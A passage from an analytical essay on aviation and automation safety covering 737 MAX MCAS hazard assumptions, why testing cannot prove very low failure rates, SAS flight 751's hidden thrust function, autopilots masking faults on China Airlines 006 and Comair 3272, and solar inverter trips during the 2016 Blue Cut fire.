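Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis had agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process. That may well be true, but the process was part of the problem because, as the National Academies found, it does not adequately characterise uncertainty in its inputs. Changing the assumed share of crews who fail from 1 percent to 50 percent would have raised the estimated lifetime crashes from 15 to about 770. A fix was needed in either case, but only someone who saw the whole range would have known how much the case for continued flying depended on the assumption about pilots.

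### How 2.5 degrees became much more

Boeing limited each MCAS movement to 2.5 degrees but did not limit how many could occur. The movements could accumulate because, according to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, and even a tap on the trim switch started the five-second countdown to another full movement.

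A pilot who never touched the switch would therefore have faced one movement of up to 2.5 degrees. Each press removed some of the unwanted trim but also allowed another movement. A pilot who removed 2 degrees each time would be 5 degrees out of trim after ten movements, and one who only tapped the switch would be almost that far out after two. Eventually the elevator could not compensate, however hard the pilot pulled on the column.

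On the Lion Air accident flight, the NTSB counted more than 20 MCAS activations in six minutes. If each had run to its limit, MCAS would have commanded a total of 50 degrees of nose-down movement, far more than an airliner's stabilizer can travel. The Satcom Guru blog post *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that repetition gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, and that Boeing should have ranked it "hazardous" for that reason. "Unlimited" fairly describes the software, since only the pilot or the mechanical stops could end the sequence.

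During development, Boeing had considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the company assumed that the pilot would completely cancel each movement before the next began. That assumption supports the conclusion, because each activation would then start from a balanced aircraft. But when the board's pilots flew the condition in a simulator, they had to give it considerable attention and keep using the trim switch to control the aircraft's pitch.

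The assumption also becomes less likely to hold with each round. If a pilot fully cancels a movement 99 times in 100, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one incomplete correction in 20 rounds is 18 percent. If the pilot succeeds 95 times in 100, the chance is 64 percent. One incomplete correction would not destroy an aircraft. Pilots may improve with practice or tire over repeated rounds, but a test with only one activation cannot show either effect.

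### One vane, several effects

On all three malfunction flights, the vane on the captain's side read too high, by about 20 degrees on the two Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. Each time, the false reading caused the dangerous stabilizer movement. It also set off alerts, such as the stick shaker and the airspeed warning, that competed for the pilots' attention and made the movement harder to diagnose.

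This undermines Boeing's estimate of the chance of recovery. Its simulator tests showed how pilots respond when the stabilizer moves and little else is wrong, but the estimate should use how often they fail under the faults that actually cause the malfunction. Suppose one crew in 10,000 fails when only the trim moves, and one in five fails when other alerts sound as well. If nine malfunctions in ten come from a bad vane, which also sets off those alerts, about 18 percent of crews fail overall, and the low failure rate in the easier case barely changes that total.

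An alert called AOA DISAGREE would have pointed to the common cause by showing the crew that the two vanes' readings did not match. Boeing intended it to be standard, but on the MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not. The House Transportation Committee noted that Boeing, the FAA and other experts did not regard the alert as critical to safety. It would have added a message to a busy cockpit, but a more informative one than another airspeed warning.

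By December 2018, FAA staff had attributed the danger to repeated nose-down commands from a single false reading. They did so on the form that accompanied the agency's risk estimate, which the U.S. House (2020) printed in a hearing record.

The vane on the Lion Air aircraft was a refurbished part with an error of 21 degrees. The repair shop and the mechanics who installed the part both missed the error. Data on how often vanes wear out or break would not necessarily include a mistake like this. Such faults are also not spread evenly over the fleet. The same vane caused a malfunction on one flight and was still on the aircraft for the next.

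### Why testing misses such cases

If a malfunction happens once in a million hours, a test programme of 4,000 hours has about a 0.4 percent chance of encountering it, so testers learn very little from a clean result. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three.

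To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way, an aircraft type would have to fly 3 billion hours without the failure. All the commercial jets in the Flight Safety Foundation's figures would need 53 years to fly that many hours at their 2014 pace. For the redesigned MAX, the FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator testing. If those had been ordinary flight hours with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is higher than the limit for a "major" malfunction.

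The rule also applies to people. To support a claim that fewer than one in 100 crews fail when they face a malfunction, a manufacturer would need 300 crews to face one without a failure. To support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, the figure implied by a function at the "major" limit, it would need 30,000 crews.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot measure the failure rates that safety-critical software is supposed to achieve, because the tests would take far too long. They also rejected an apparent shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and engineers multiply the versions' modest failure rates to get a tiny one. This calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming that to the required precision would take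 as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if an observer starts with no view about a system's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, they should give it only about a 50 percent chance of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer can therefore have modest confidence that the system will survive the next thousand, but almost no confidence that it will survive the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as sound development methods and experience with similar products, and found it useful but too weakly connected to failure rates to justify confidence over such long periods.

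The 737 NG was similar to the MAX and, as the FAA's advisory board noted, had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS. Since the NG used the same vanes, its record is good evidence of how often they fail. But a failed vane couldn't move the stabilizer on the NG, so the record is not evidence of how pilots cope when it can.

Engineers inject faults and choose the hardest conditions, so an hour of testing is worth many hours of ordinary flying. But they can inject only the faults they have thought of. Boeing injected stabilizer movement when it needed to inject a false vane reading. Checking the software against its specification would not have exposed the mistake either, because the specification included the repeated commands.

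### What the redesign changed

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, reduced both the malfunction rate and the chance that a malfunction would defeat the crew.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One vane per flight | Both vanes, with no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Fewer malfunctions |
| Repetition | Another command five seconds after each use of the trim switch | One command until the angle of attack returns to a low value | Movements no longer accumulate |
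| Authority | A fixed movement regardless of stabilizer position | A stop while the column alone can still control pitch | A slow response is survivable |
| Alerts | AOA DISAGREE only with an optional display | AOA DISAGREE on every aircraft | Easier diagnosis |

Comparing the two vanes would have prevented MCAS from activating on any of the three malfunction flights. In principle, it also makes malfunctions extremely rare. If each vane independently reads too high once in a million hours, both will do so on the same two-hour flight at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹² per hour. But if even one such fault in 100 affects both vanes, perhaps because the same shop made the same calibration error twice, the rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, thousands of times higher. The less well-known changes to maintenance are therefore important. The vane's manufacturer added an independent final check for calibration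 errors to its repair manual, and airlines had to test both vanes on every aircraft before returning it to service.

MCAS now compares the angle-of-attack vanes and stops working whenever they disagree. This is a drawback because the MAX needs MCAS to meet the rules on how heavy the control column must feel. But flight tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour complied with the rules even with MCAS off. Losing the function was much less dangerous than having it act on a false reading.

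The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Applying this standard, Boeing and the FAA found another very rare fault, inside the flight control computer, that would have required a prompt response from the crew. Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands.

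With these changes, a crew that had never heard of MCAS would have had a much better chance of surviving a faulty vane. The FAA still added MCAS to the training requirements and approved eight new or revised procedures. Every US airline pilot had to complete the training, including a simulator session, before flying the MAX.

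## What pilots did when a system they did not know about acted

On 27 December 1991, SAS flight 751 lost both engines after an automated function that nobody at the airline knew about had increased their power. The MD-81 had taken off from Stockholm for Copenhagen with 129 people aboard and clear ice on its wings that the de-icing had not removed. The ice broke off at liftoff and went into the two rear engines, which both failed within 80 seconds. The pilots glided down through cloud towards a field, where the aircraft hit trees and broke into three pieces, but everyone survived.

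The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) attributes the crash mainly to SAS's routines for finding and removing ice. It also names two contributory causes: the pilots had not been trained to recognise and correct an engine surge, and a function called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) had advanced the throttles without their knowledge.

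### Automatic Thrust Restoration on SAS flight 751

In a surge, the compressor can no longer push air against the high pressure inside the engine, and the airflow violently reverses. Pilots normally stop a surge by reducing power. Adding power makes the surges stronger.

ATR was developed because of a procedure that SAS did not use. Some airlines reduce power soon after takeoff to make less noise over nearby houses. If an engine fails during this climb, the other is running at reduced power when the aircraft needs more. After the FAA raised concerns about the procedure, the MD-80 series received ATR, which detected an engine failure and restored power automatically. The FAA certified it in March 1983, and it became standard equipment even for airlines that did not use the procedure.

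ATR armed itself when three conditions held:

- The flight director, which displays steering guidance to the pilots, was in its takeoff setting.
- The aircraft was more than 350 feet above the ground.
- Both engines were below go-around thrust, the setting for abandoning a landing.

Once armed, the system compared the engines. One of its triggers was a difference between them of at least 0.25 in pressure ratio (outlet pressure divided by inlet pressure, a measure of thrust) together with at least 7 percent in fan speed. The autothrottle would then push the throttles forward until one engine reached go-around thrust.

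On flight 751 the first surge produced a pressure-ratio difference of 0.286 and a fan-speed difference of 19.4 percentage points, so ATR activated as if the right engine had failed. But the right engine was still running, and the autothrottle always moved both throttles together, so ATR increased power to the surging engine as well as to the left one, which the ice had also damaged. The thrust target rose as the aircraft climbed, so the throttles kept advancing.

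| Seconds after the captain began to raise the nose | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 | The right engine surges for the first time, with its throttle at about 70 percent |
| 26 | ATR activates |
| 35 | Both throttles begin to advance |
| 43 | The captain has pulled the right throttle back slightly, but the surging continues |
| 64 | The left engine surges for the first time, with its throttle at about 89 percent |
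| 76 | The right engine fails |
| 78 | The left engine fails |

The cockpit did show that something had changed. A label on the instrument panel switched from "CLMP", which meant the throttles were holding their position, to "EPR G/A". The light on the takeoff button went out, the one on the go-around button came on, and the throttle levers moved. But ATR had no lamp of its own. Another function on the same aircraft, which increased fuel flow after an engine failure, had both a lamp and an off switch. The SAS pilots were dealing with bangs and vibration that made the engine instruments hard to read. They noticed none of the signs of ATR and never realised that the left engine was surging.

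Two manuals described Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR), but neither used that name until 1992, nine years after certification. The FAA-approved flight manual covered it under "Manual Thrust Cutback Procedures for Noise Abatement", and the manufacturer's operating manual covered it under "Select Flight Director/Autopilot Takeoff Mode". The manufacturer had also left the function out of the manual it used for its delivery test flights.

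The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation held SAS responsible for the gap, because every operator must know these manuals and a careful enough reading would have revealed the function. That fairly describes the airline's duty, but an airline that does not fly a noise-abatement procedure has an obvious reason to skip the chapter about it. The chapter's heading described the function's original purpose, although by then the function could activate on any takeoff.

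The manuals also could not have described the danger ATR posed on flight 751, because when the FAA approved the system, it had not foreseen that a surge could trigger ATR and that ATR would then increase power on the surging engine. A pilot who had read the description would have expected ATR to help after an engine failure. That pilot might have noticed the changed label sooner, as the investigators believed, but would still have had to work out that ATR was doing harm.

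The investigators thought that both engines would probably have kept running if the pilots had reduced power enough on the right and kept it unchanged on the left. Training in surges might have led the captain to pull the right throttle back further, but by itself it would not have given the pilots a reason to look for an automatic increase on the left. After the accident, the FAA ordered the flight manual changed to warn that a surge could activate ATR and to list disconnecting the autothrottle as the first step. The investigators also wanted airlines that did not use the quiet climb to be able to switch ATR off.

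### Three 737 MAX crews with a faulty vane

The three flights on which MCAS malfunctioned allow a rough comparison of how crews responded with different amounts of information. The first two crews had no description of MCAS in their manuals or training. By the third flight, the FAA had told airlines about the symptoms of a faulty vane, and Boeing had described MCAS by name in a message to operators.

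| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about MCAS | None | None | FAA directive and Boeing message |
| First nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Response | Trimmed against several movements, then used the cutout switches | Trimmed against more than 20 movements | Trimmed against two movements, then used the cutout switches, but apparently reconnected the motor later |
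| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

On all three flights the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds, about as long as a full 2.5-degree MCAS movement takes. Pressing the trim switch would have ended it early, so it appears that no crew used the switch effectively during that time. The Ethiopian captain began to trim roughly 12 seconds after the movement began, about three seconds after it ended. Boeing had assumed a response within about four seconds. Pilots may have pulled on the column sooner, but that did not stop MCAS.

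The test pilot in Boeing's 2012 simulator session had been about as slow, taking more than ten seconds to respond. In a letter to the FAA, Senator Charles Grassley cited a finding that the pilot considered the condition catastrophic. The four-second assumption became much harder to defend after three airline crews also let the first movement finish.

#### The crew that landed

After several nose-down movements, the captain of the first Lion Air crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and disconnected the trim motor with the cutout switches. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once. This showed that the motor was involved, so the captain disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit also helped them.

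The crew had stopped the movements without knowing their cause, so they could not tell the mechanics what was wrong. According to the NTSB, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. The false reading from the vane had caused all of these. According to a summary of the Indonesian accident investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019), the defect entry was incomplete and the fault remained. The captain had not recorded that the stick shaker had run throughout the flight or that the crew had disconnected the trim motor.

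A line about MCAS in the manual would have linked the trim movements to the vane. It might not have changed how this crew flew, but it could have changed the repair and so protected the next crew.

#### An alert that could not appear

The AOA DISAGREE alert should have alerted the crew and the mechanics to a possible problem with the angle-of-attack vane, even if they had never heard of MCAS, but it did not work on Lion Air's aircraft. Boeing had discovered the defect in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided to postpone the repair until a later software update and did not tell airlines or the FAA about the defect until after the crash.

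The documentation left out MCAS, which all of the aircraft had, but described an AOA DISAGREE alert that most of them could not give. A mechanic who knew the documentation well and saw a list of airspeed and altitude faults could reasonably take the absence of the alert as evidence that the angle-of-attack vanes agreed.

#### The crew that kept trimming

On the next flight, the captain's stick shaker activated as the aircraft left the runway, and the crew saw the same disagreement in airspeed and altitude. The first officer asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and later for its speed. So before MCAS first acted, both pilots already had a pressing problem that did not look like a trim problem.

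After the first two movements, the crew extended the flaps and left them out for almost two minutes. The movements stopped because MCAS could act only with the flaps fully retracted, and they resumed when the crew retracted the flaps. This seems to me the clearest place where a short description of MCAS would have helped. If the pilots had known that it worked only with the flaps up, they would have recognized from the pause what they were dealing with and how to keep it off.

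The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, but did not fully cancel the last few. The captain had trimmed successfully for minutes before handing control to the first officer shortly before the end of the flight. The first officer's presses were too short, and the first officer seems not to have known how much the captain's trimming had helped keep the aircraft level.

According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators concluded that the malfunction led to interactions that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve". They also faulted the reliance on one vane and the assumptions about how crews would respond.

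### The Ethiopian flight as a test of disclosure

The FAA's November 2018 directive revised the flight manual to describe the effects of a false reading from a vane, including a control column that took more force to hold as the stabilizer repeatedly moved nose down. Pilots were to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. According to a note, they could first use the electric trim to reduce the force on the column.

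Shortly after takeoff, the reading from the captain's vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, and the crew faced much the same alerts as on the Lion Air flights. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, and the captain trimmed back only part of the way. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. The captain fully reversed this second movement, but part of the first remained. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them.

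The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the trim motor after the system had moved the trim twice, whereas the first Lion Air crew took several movements to do so and the second never used the switches. The directive is a plausible explanation for the difference, though a comparison of three crews cannot prove it. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down when the motor stopped, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The first officer could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the rising speed made the wheel harder to move.

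About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief nose-up electric trim commands. The NTSB took these as a sign that the motor was connected again. The commands corrected little of the trim, and five seconds later MCAS commanded another nose-down movement. The aircraft pitched down and did not recover.

The directive had given pilots a way to stop MCAS, but it mentioned trimming first only as an option, in a note. A useful warning would have made full trimming a step in the procedure. Pilots would probably also have needed to practise it, since they had to do it while distracted by the stick shaker and several alerts.

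The NTSB made a related comparison with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the problem or connect it to the right procedure. Airline pilots know that their aircraft have airspeed probes, but the crew still needed to recognise which problem they had. The NTSB recommended that aircraft systems show pilots which action takes priority when many alerts appear at once.

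#### The dispute over the crew

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to the repeated MCAS commands and treated them as unrecoverable. The American investigators agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. In their view, the pilots had trimmed too little and mismanaged engine power. French investigators made similar criticisms and added that the crew had not carried out the procedures for an approaching stall and for unreliable airspeed before MCAS first acted.

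The two sides also disagreed about the vane. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical or manufacturing fault, while the Americans thought an object, probably a bird, had struck it. All three countries had an interest in the outcome, since Ethiopia owns the airline, Boeing is American, and the engines come from a joint American and French company.

The American and French criticisms of the flying seem well founded. Fuller use of the trim switches would have taken the load off the column, and less power would have kept the speed down. But the crew's mistakes do not show that the system was adequately safe. Boeing's ranking of the malfunction as "major" depended on nearly every airline crew handling it, and a loss that the crew could have avoided is as much evidence against that assumption as an unavoidable one. The NTSB had itself said in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences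 of human error.

### What simulator experiments found

Experienced pilots often fail to notice a changed label, as the SAS crew did. In 2007 Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported an experiment in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a difficult one-hour scenario in a full simulator while equipment tracked their eyes. The pilots watched basic information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the displays that show what the automation is doing. They often missed automatic changes of mode. Sometimes they looked at the new label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. These pilots had trained on the automation, so a label for a function that a crew has never heard of is even less likely to help.

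Other experiments tested how well pilots carry out procedures they already know. In a study published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected. The researchers suspected that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in responding but little in recognising what has gone wrong.

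Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in 2017 with 20 airline pilots, who practised recovering from a stall in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced one expected stall and one unexpected one. When surprised, they had more trouble following the steps they had just practised, particularly pushing the nose down. In the 1990s, Beringer and Harris gave general-aviation pilots simulated autopilot faults, including runaway trim. The pilots often took longer to respond than the three seconds certification guidance allowed.

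These results weaken the claim that a crew only needs to know a general procedure. They also weaken the claim that a paragraph in the manual would have been enough, because the pilots in the stall experiments knew what a stall was. None of the experiments varied whether pilots had been told that a system existed, so the results cannot show how many crews a description of MCAS would have saved.

An experiment could measure this directly by giving two groups of crews the same faulty vane and describing MCAS to only one group. If the description raised the recovery rate from one-third to two-thirds, about 35 crews per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than took part in the Casner or Landman studies, but far fewer than the thousands needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

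### The load reduction device and smoke in the cockpit

A more recent case on the 737 MAX involves a mechanical device with no software. If a fan blade breaks, the engine becomes unbalanced and shakes hard enough to threaten the engine and the wing. The load reduction device in the MAX's LEAP-1B engine reduces the vibration by letting some bolts near the engine's forward oil reserve separate. But this can release more than a quart of oil into the system that supplies air to the cabin and cockpit, where it arrives as smoke.

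A system the pilots did not know about acted on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023, both times after a bird strike. In March, near Havana, a bird hit the right engine and smoke filled the cabin. In December, near New Orleans, a bird hit the left engine and smoke entered the cockpit. Both aircraft landed safely.

The New Orleans flight had 139 people aboard and was climbing through about 1,000 feet when the pilots heard a thump and the aircraft began to shake. They had started the checklist for severe engine damage when white smoke appeared. The crew estimated that it filled the cockpit within five seconds, according to NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026). The first officer could not see the captain clearly. The captain could barely read the instruments and expected to have to fly by the head-up display alone, a transparent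 screen at eye level.

The smoke began to clear when the first officer followed the checklist and pulled the engine fire switch. As with the first Lion Air crew, a procedure for a broader problem worked even though the pilots had not diagnosed the cause. But the conditions were favourable, with daylight, good visibility, experienced pilots and a head-up display on the captain's side. The captain, who also assessed other pilots, thought the same event would have been "extremely challenging" at night or in bad weather.

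Pilots needed to know that protecting the engine could fill the cockpit with smoke and that the fire switch would help stop it, though they had no reason to know how the bolts separated. In February 2024 Boeing issued a bulletin on the effects of the device. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reports that Boeing also changed the crew operations manual that year to explain the system and the steps for limiting smoke.

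Boeing was slow to treat the smoke as a safety problem. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, the company's review board decided that the Havana event was not a safety concern. In January 2024 it told the FAA that the New Orleans event did not meet its criteria for a safety issue either, but reversed that decision three days later.

The NTSB did not learn of the New Orleans event until November 2024, almost a year after it happened. Its rules require airlines to report in-flight fires and engines that throw out debris. This engine had released oil, which did not count as debris, and the oil had produced smoke but no fire, so Southwest did not have to report it. The rule, like the original hazard assessment for MCAS, depended on someone having anticipated how the malfunction would occur.

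Inside the FAA, one team wanted all MAX operators to change their takeoff procedures until a permanent fix was ready. Another team, which had the final say, argued that the change would increase pilots' workload and could introduce new hazards. FlightGlobal reported that the agency decided against immediate steps in November 2024. Pilots' unions also disagreed with each other. One said current procedures were effective, while another thought this understated how serious an event could be.

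Telling pilots about the smoke was a separate issue from the dispute over takeoff procedures. In June 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that the FAA ensure airlines inform their crews, with emphasis on Boeing's changes to the manuals. NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* calls it critical that pilots be "fully aware" of possible smoke during takeoff or landing. The FAA agreed with the recommendations and, FlightGlobal reported, said it had already alerted operators.

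An alert to operators had not reached everyone by 2026. Officials at one pilots' association told the US Department of Transportation's inspector general that some pilots might not know about the device's effects. *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2026), the resulting audit, called for further assessment even though the FAA had followed its policy. The inspector general also found that training simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke.

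In May 2026 the NTSB addressed that gap in training. Existing rules did not require airline pilots to experience simulated smoke in the cockpit. An instructor who chose to include it would just announce that smoke was filling the cockpit, and the crew would respond while they could still see clearly. The New Orleans captain said classroom discussion of stress and surprise had not prepared them for the event. The NTSB recommended realistic exercises, and had tried lenses inside oxygen masks that make the controls harder to see.

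Boeing and the engine's manufacturer, CFM International, are developing software that detects when the device has activated and automatically closes the valve the smoky air passes through. The NTSB expects this to work faster than the pilots and reduce their workload. According to the inspector general's April 2026 audit, the fix was expected to be complete during 2026 and installed across the fleet by mid-2028. As of January 2026, nobody had reported another activation. US airlines were flying 612 of the affected Boeing aircraft in May 2025, and Boeing was still delivering more.

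## Corrections that hide a growing fault or all act at once

An autopilot can hide a developing fault almost as well as an undisclosed function can, even though every airline pilot trains on it, knows roughly what it does and can switch it off. While the autopilot compensates for the fault, the instruments that pilots watch most closely keep showing normal readings. The pilots may learn of the fault only when the autopilot reaches its limit, and by then the aircraft can be nearly out of control.

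### The engine failure on China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at about 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. The left wing's engines pushed harder than the right wing's, which turned the nose to the right and tended to drop the right wing. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder. The 747's autopilot could not use the rudder in cruise, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, which moves the roll controls on the wings.

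The aircraft could not hold its speed at that height on three engines. As it slowed, the roll controls became less effective and the autopilot had to turn the wheel further. The crew were busy trying to restore the engine. The captain eventually disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, but he had not applied any rudder. The aircraft rolled right, nosed over and fell into cloud, and the captain regained control only at about 9,500 feet. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* reports a peak force of 5.1 g and 24 people injured, two of them seriously.

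The NTSB mainly blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments. It added that the captain had relied too heavily on the autopilot, which had masked the approaching loss of control.

An example with invented numbers shows why the end came so suddenly. Suppose a fault pushes an aircraft to the right with a force that grows by one unit every ten seconds, and the autopilot can oppose up to 20 units. For 200 seconds the wings stay level, and the only sign of trouble is how much force the autopilot is applying. At 220 seconds the unopposed force is two units, so the aircraft is rolling gently. If the autopilot disconnects then, the pilot suddenly has to counter all 22 units. A warning light that came on when the autopilot reached half its limit would have given the crew 100 seconds' notice before it reached the full limit.

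### The ice on Comair flight 3272

On 9 January 1997 the autopilot was flying Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, through turns, descents and speed reductions on its approach to Detroit. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice probably built up on the wings between 7,000 and 4,000 feet, and the pilots might not have been able to see it. The NTSB thought FAA publications at the time could mislead pilots by describing "trace" icing as not hazardous.

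The crew had accepted a fairly low speed from air traffic control and was flying with the flaps retracted. In the last left turn, the ice made the aircraft bank more steeply than the autopilot commanded, so the autopilot turned the wheel to the right to reduce the bank. Once the bank passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected automatically, which removed its correction. The aircraft rolled almost upside down and dived into the ground, killing all 29 people aboard.

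The stall warning did not help either, because it did not account for ice, which makes a wing stall at a smaller angle of attack. Flight Safety Foundation (1999) quotes the NTSB's statement of probable cause, which lists the FAA's inadequate certification standards for icing first and the low speed as a contributing factor.

The NTSB also found that flying on autopilot might have kept the pilots from noticing the aircraft's gradual loss of performance. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the wheel needing more and more force to the right, and could have sped up. The board recommended that pilots fly by hand in icing conditions. It was still giving similar advice in December 2008, when it told pilots to turn off or limit the autopilot to "feel" changes in handling (AINonline, 2009). The flight manual for the Bombardier Q400, a common turboprop, required this only in severe icing.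 But hand-flying occupies a pilot during an approach in bad weather, when the workload is already high.

### Norman's case for continuous feedback

The psychologist Donald Norman drew a different lesson from China Airlines 006. In *The "problem" of automation* (1990), he argued that designers had given operators too little feedback, not that they had automated too much. In his view, automation had reached an "intermediate level of intelligence". It could take over work that people used to do, but it couldn't handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed the way a colleague would.

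Norman compared a captain who hands the controls to an autopilot with one who hands them to the first officer. The autopilot corrects for a growing problem silently, so the captain will discover it only by chance. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more. In another of Norman's examples, an airliner was leaking fuel from one wing and the autopilot was compensating for the imbalance. The captain happened to notice that the control wheel was at an angle, and the crew confirmed the problem by disconnecting the autopilot.

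Norman wanted this kind of feedback to be continual, so that an operator could follow a trend instead of waiting for an alarm. Designers could achieve this by making automation either less capable, to keep people involved, or more capable, so that it could explain its actions.

A spoken message that the autopilot was holding the control wheel far to the left would probably have saved China Airlines 006. The problem grew over minutes, and the message would have pointed directly to the missing rudder input. Another instrument would have achieved little, because the distracted crew had already overlooked the wheel turning to the left in front of them and the working attitude indicators. The message would have had to come before the captain disconnected the autopilot, because once the aircraft was tumbling through cloud, the crew did not believe their attitude indicators.

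The case is weaker for Comair because the strong pull to the left developed within seconds, in the final turn. After the crash, the NTSB recommended an audible warning whenever an aircraft banks more steeply than its autopilot is allowed to command. That warning would have sounded only shortly before the autopilot disconnected at 45 degrees. The earlier sign was the gradual loss of performance, which an autopilot that reported only its roll corrections would not have revealed. Pilots who believed that a trace of ice was harmless might also have dismissed a mild message about performance.

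Human colleagues don't always give the feedback Norman had in mind, either. Before the captain of Lion Air 610 handed over the controls, he had hidden the problem from the first officer by coping with it, much as an autopilot would.

### Solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

An autopilot's correction matters because a single controller can have a large effect. On a power grid, the devices with protective settings are usually far too small to matter individually, but thousands of them can act at the same moment.

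Solar inverters turn the direct current from panels into alternating current for the grid. Suppose 1,000 inverters each supply one megawatt, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being off at any moment. If they switch off independently, one is off on average, and the chance of ten or more being off together is about one in nine million. If they all switch off in response to the same dip in voltage, the average is still one, but one time in 1,000 the grid loses all 1,000 megawatts. A common cause can link separate devices, as one faulty vane linked the alarms in a 737 MAX cockpit, and testing a single inverter would not reveal that link.

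Something similar happened in southern California on 16 August 2016, when the Blue Cut fire burned towards a group of high-voltage lines. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes what followed. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main power grids.

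At 11:45 a.m. the fire short-circuited two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line. The line's protection correctly cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. The fault did not cut off any solar plants, but their output fell by 1,178 MW.

The largest part of the loss, about 700 MW, came from a mistaken frequency reading. A North American grid runs at 60 Hz, or 60 cycles a second, and a large fall in frequency means that generation has dropped well short of demand. One model of inverter shut down if it measured 57 Hz or less for 10 milliseconds, less than a single cycle. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, but the fault had abruptly shifted the timing of the voltage wave. If a device times one cycle and a fault delays the wave by 19 degrees, that cycle lasts about 5 percent longer and the device calculates 57 Hz, even if the grid is still running at 60. The inverters used a more elaborate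 method to track the wave but made the same kind of error.

Another 450 MW or so went through momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is outside a set range. Most inverters did this when voltage fell below 90 percent of normal. The voltage recovered almost at once, but the inverters took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. A further 100 MW shut down for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found. (These figures are rough and add up to slightly more than the measured total.)

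#### Why the settings surprised grid operators

Written rules covered these settings, but people interpreted them differently. A table in NERC's standard listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz. NERC meant that a generator was allowed to disconnect at that frequency if it needed to protect itself, but manufacturers thought it was required to. Some manufacturers also called momentary cessation "ride through" because the inverter stayed connected, while grid engineers used the term to mean continuing to supply power during a fault.

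Many of the settings came from a standard for generators under 10 MW on local distribution networks. A small generator can be dangerous if it keeps running after its neighbourhood loses grid supply, so early disconnection made sense there. Electrical codes then led developers of large plants on the transmission grid to buy inverters certified to that standard, although early disconnection was a problem on that grid.

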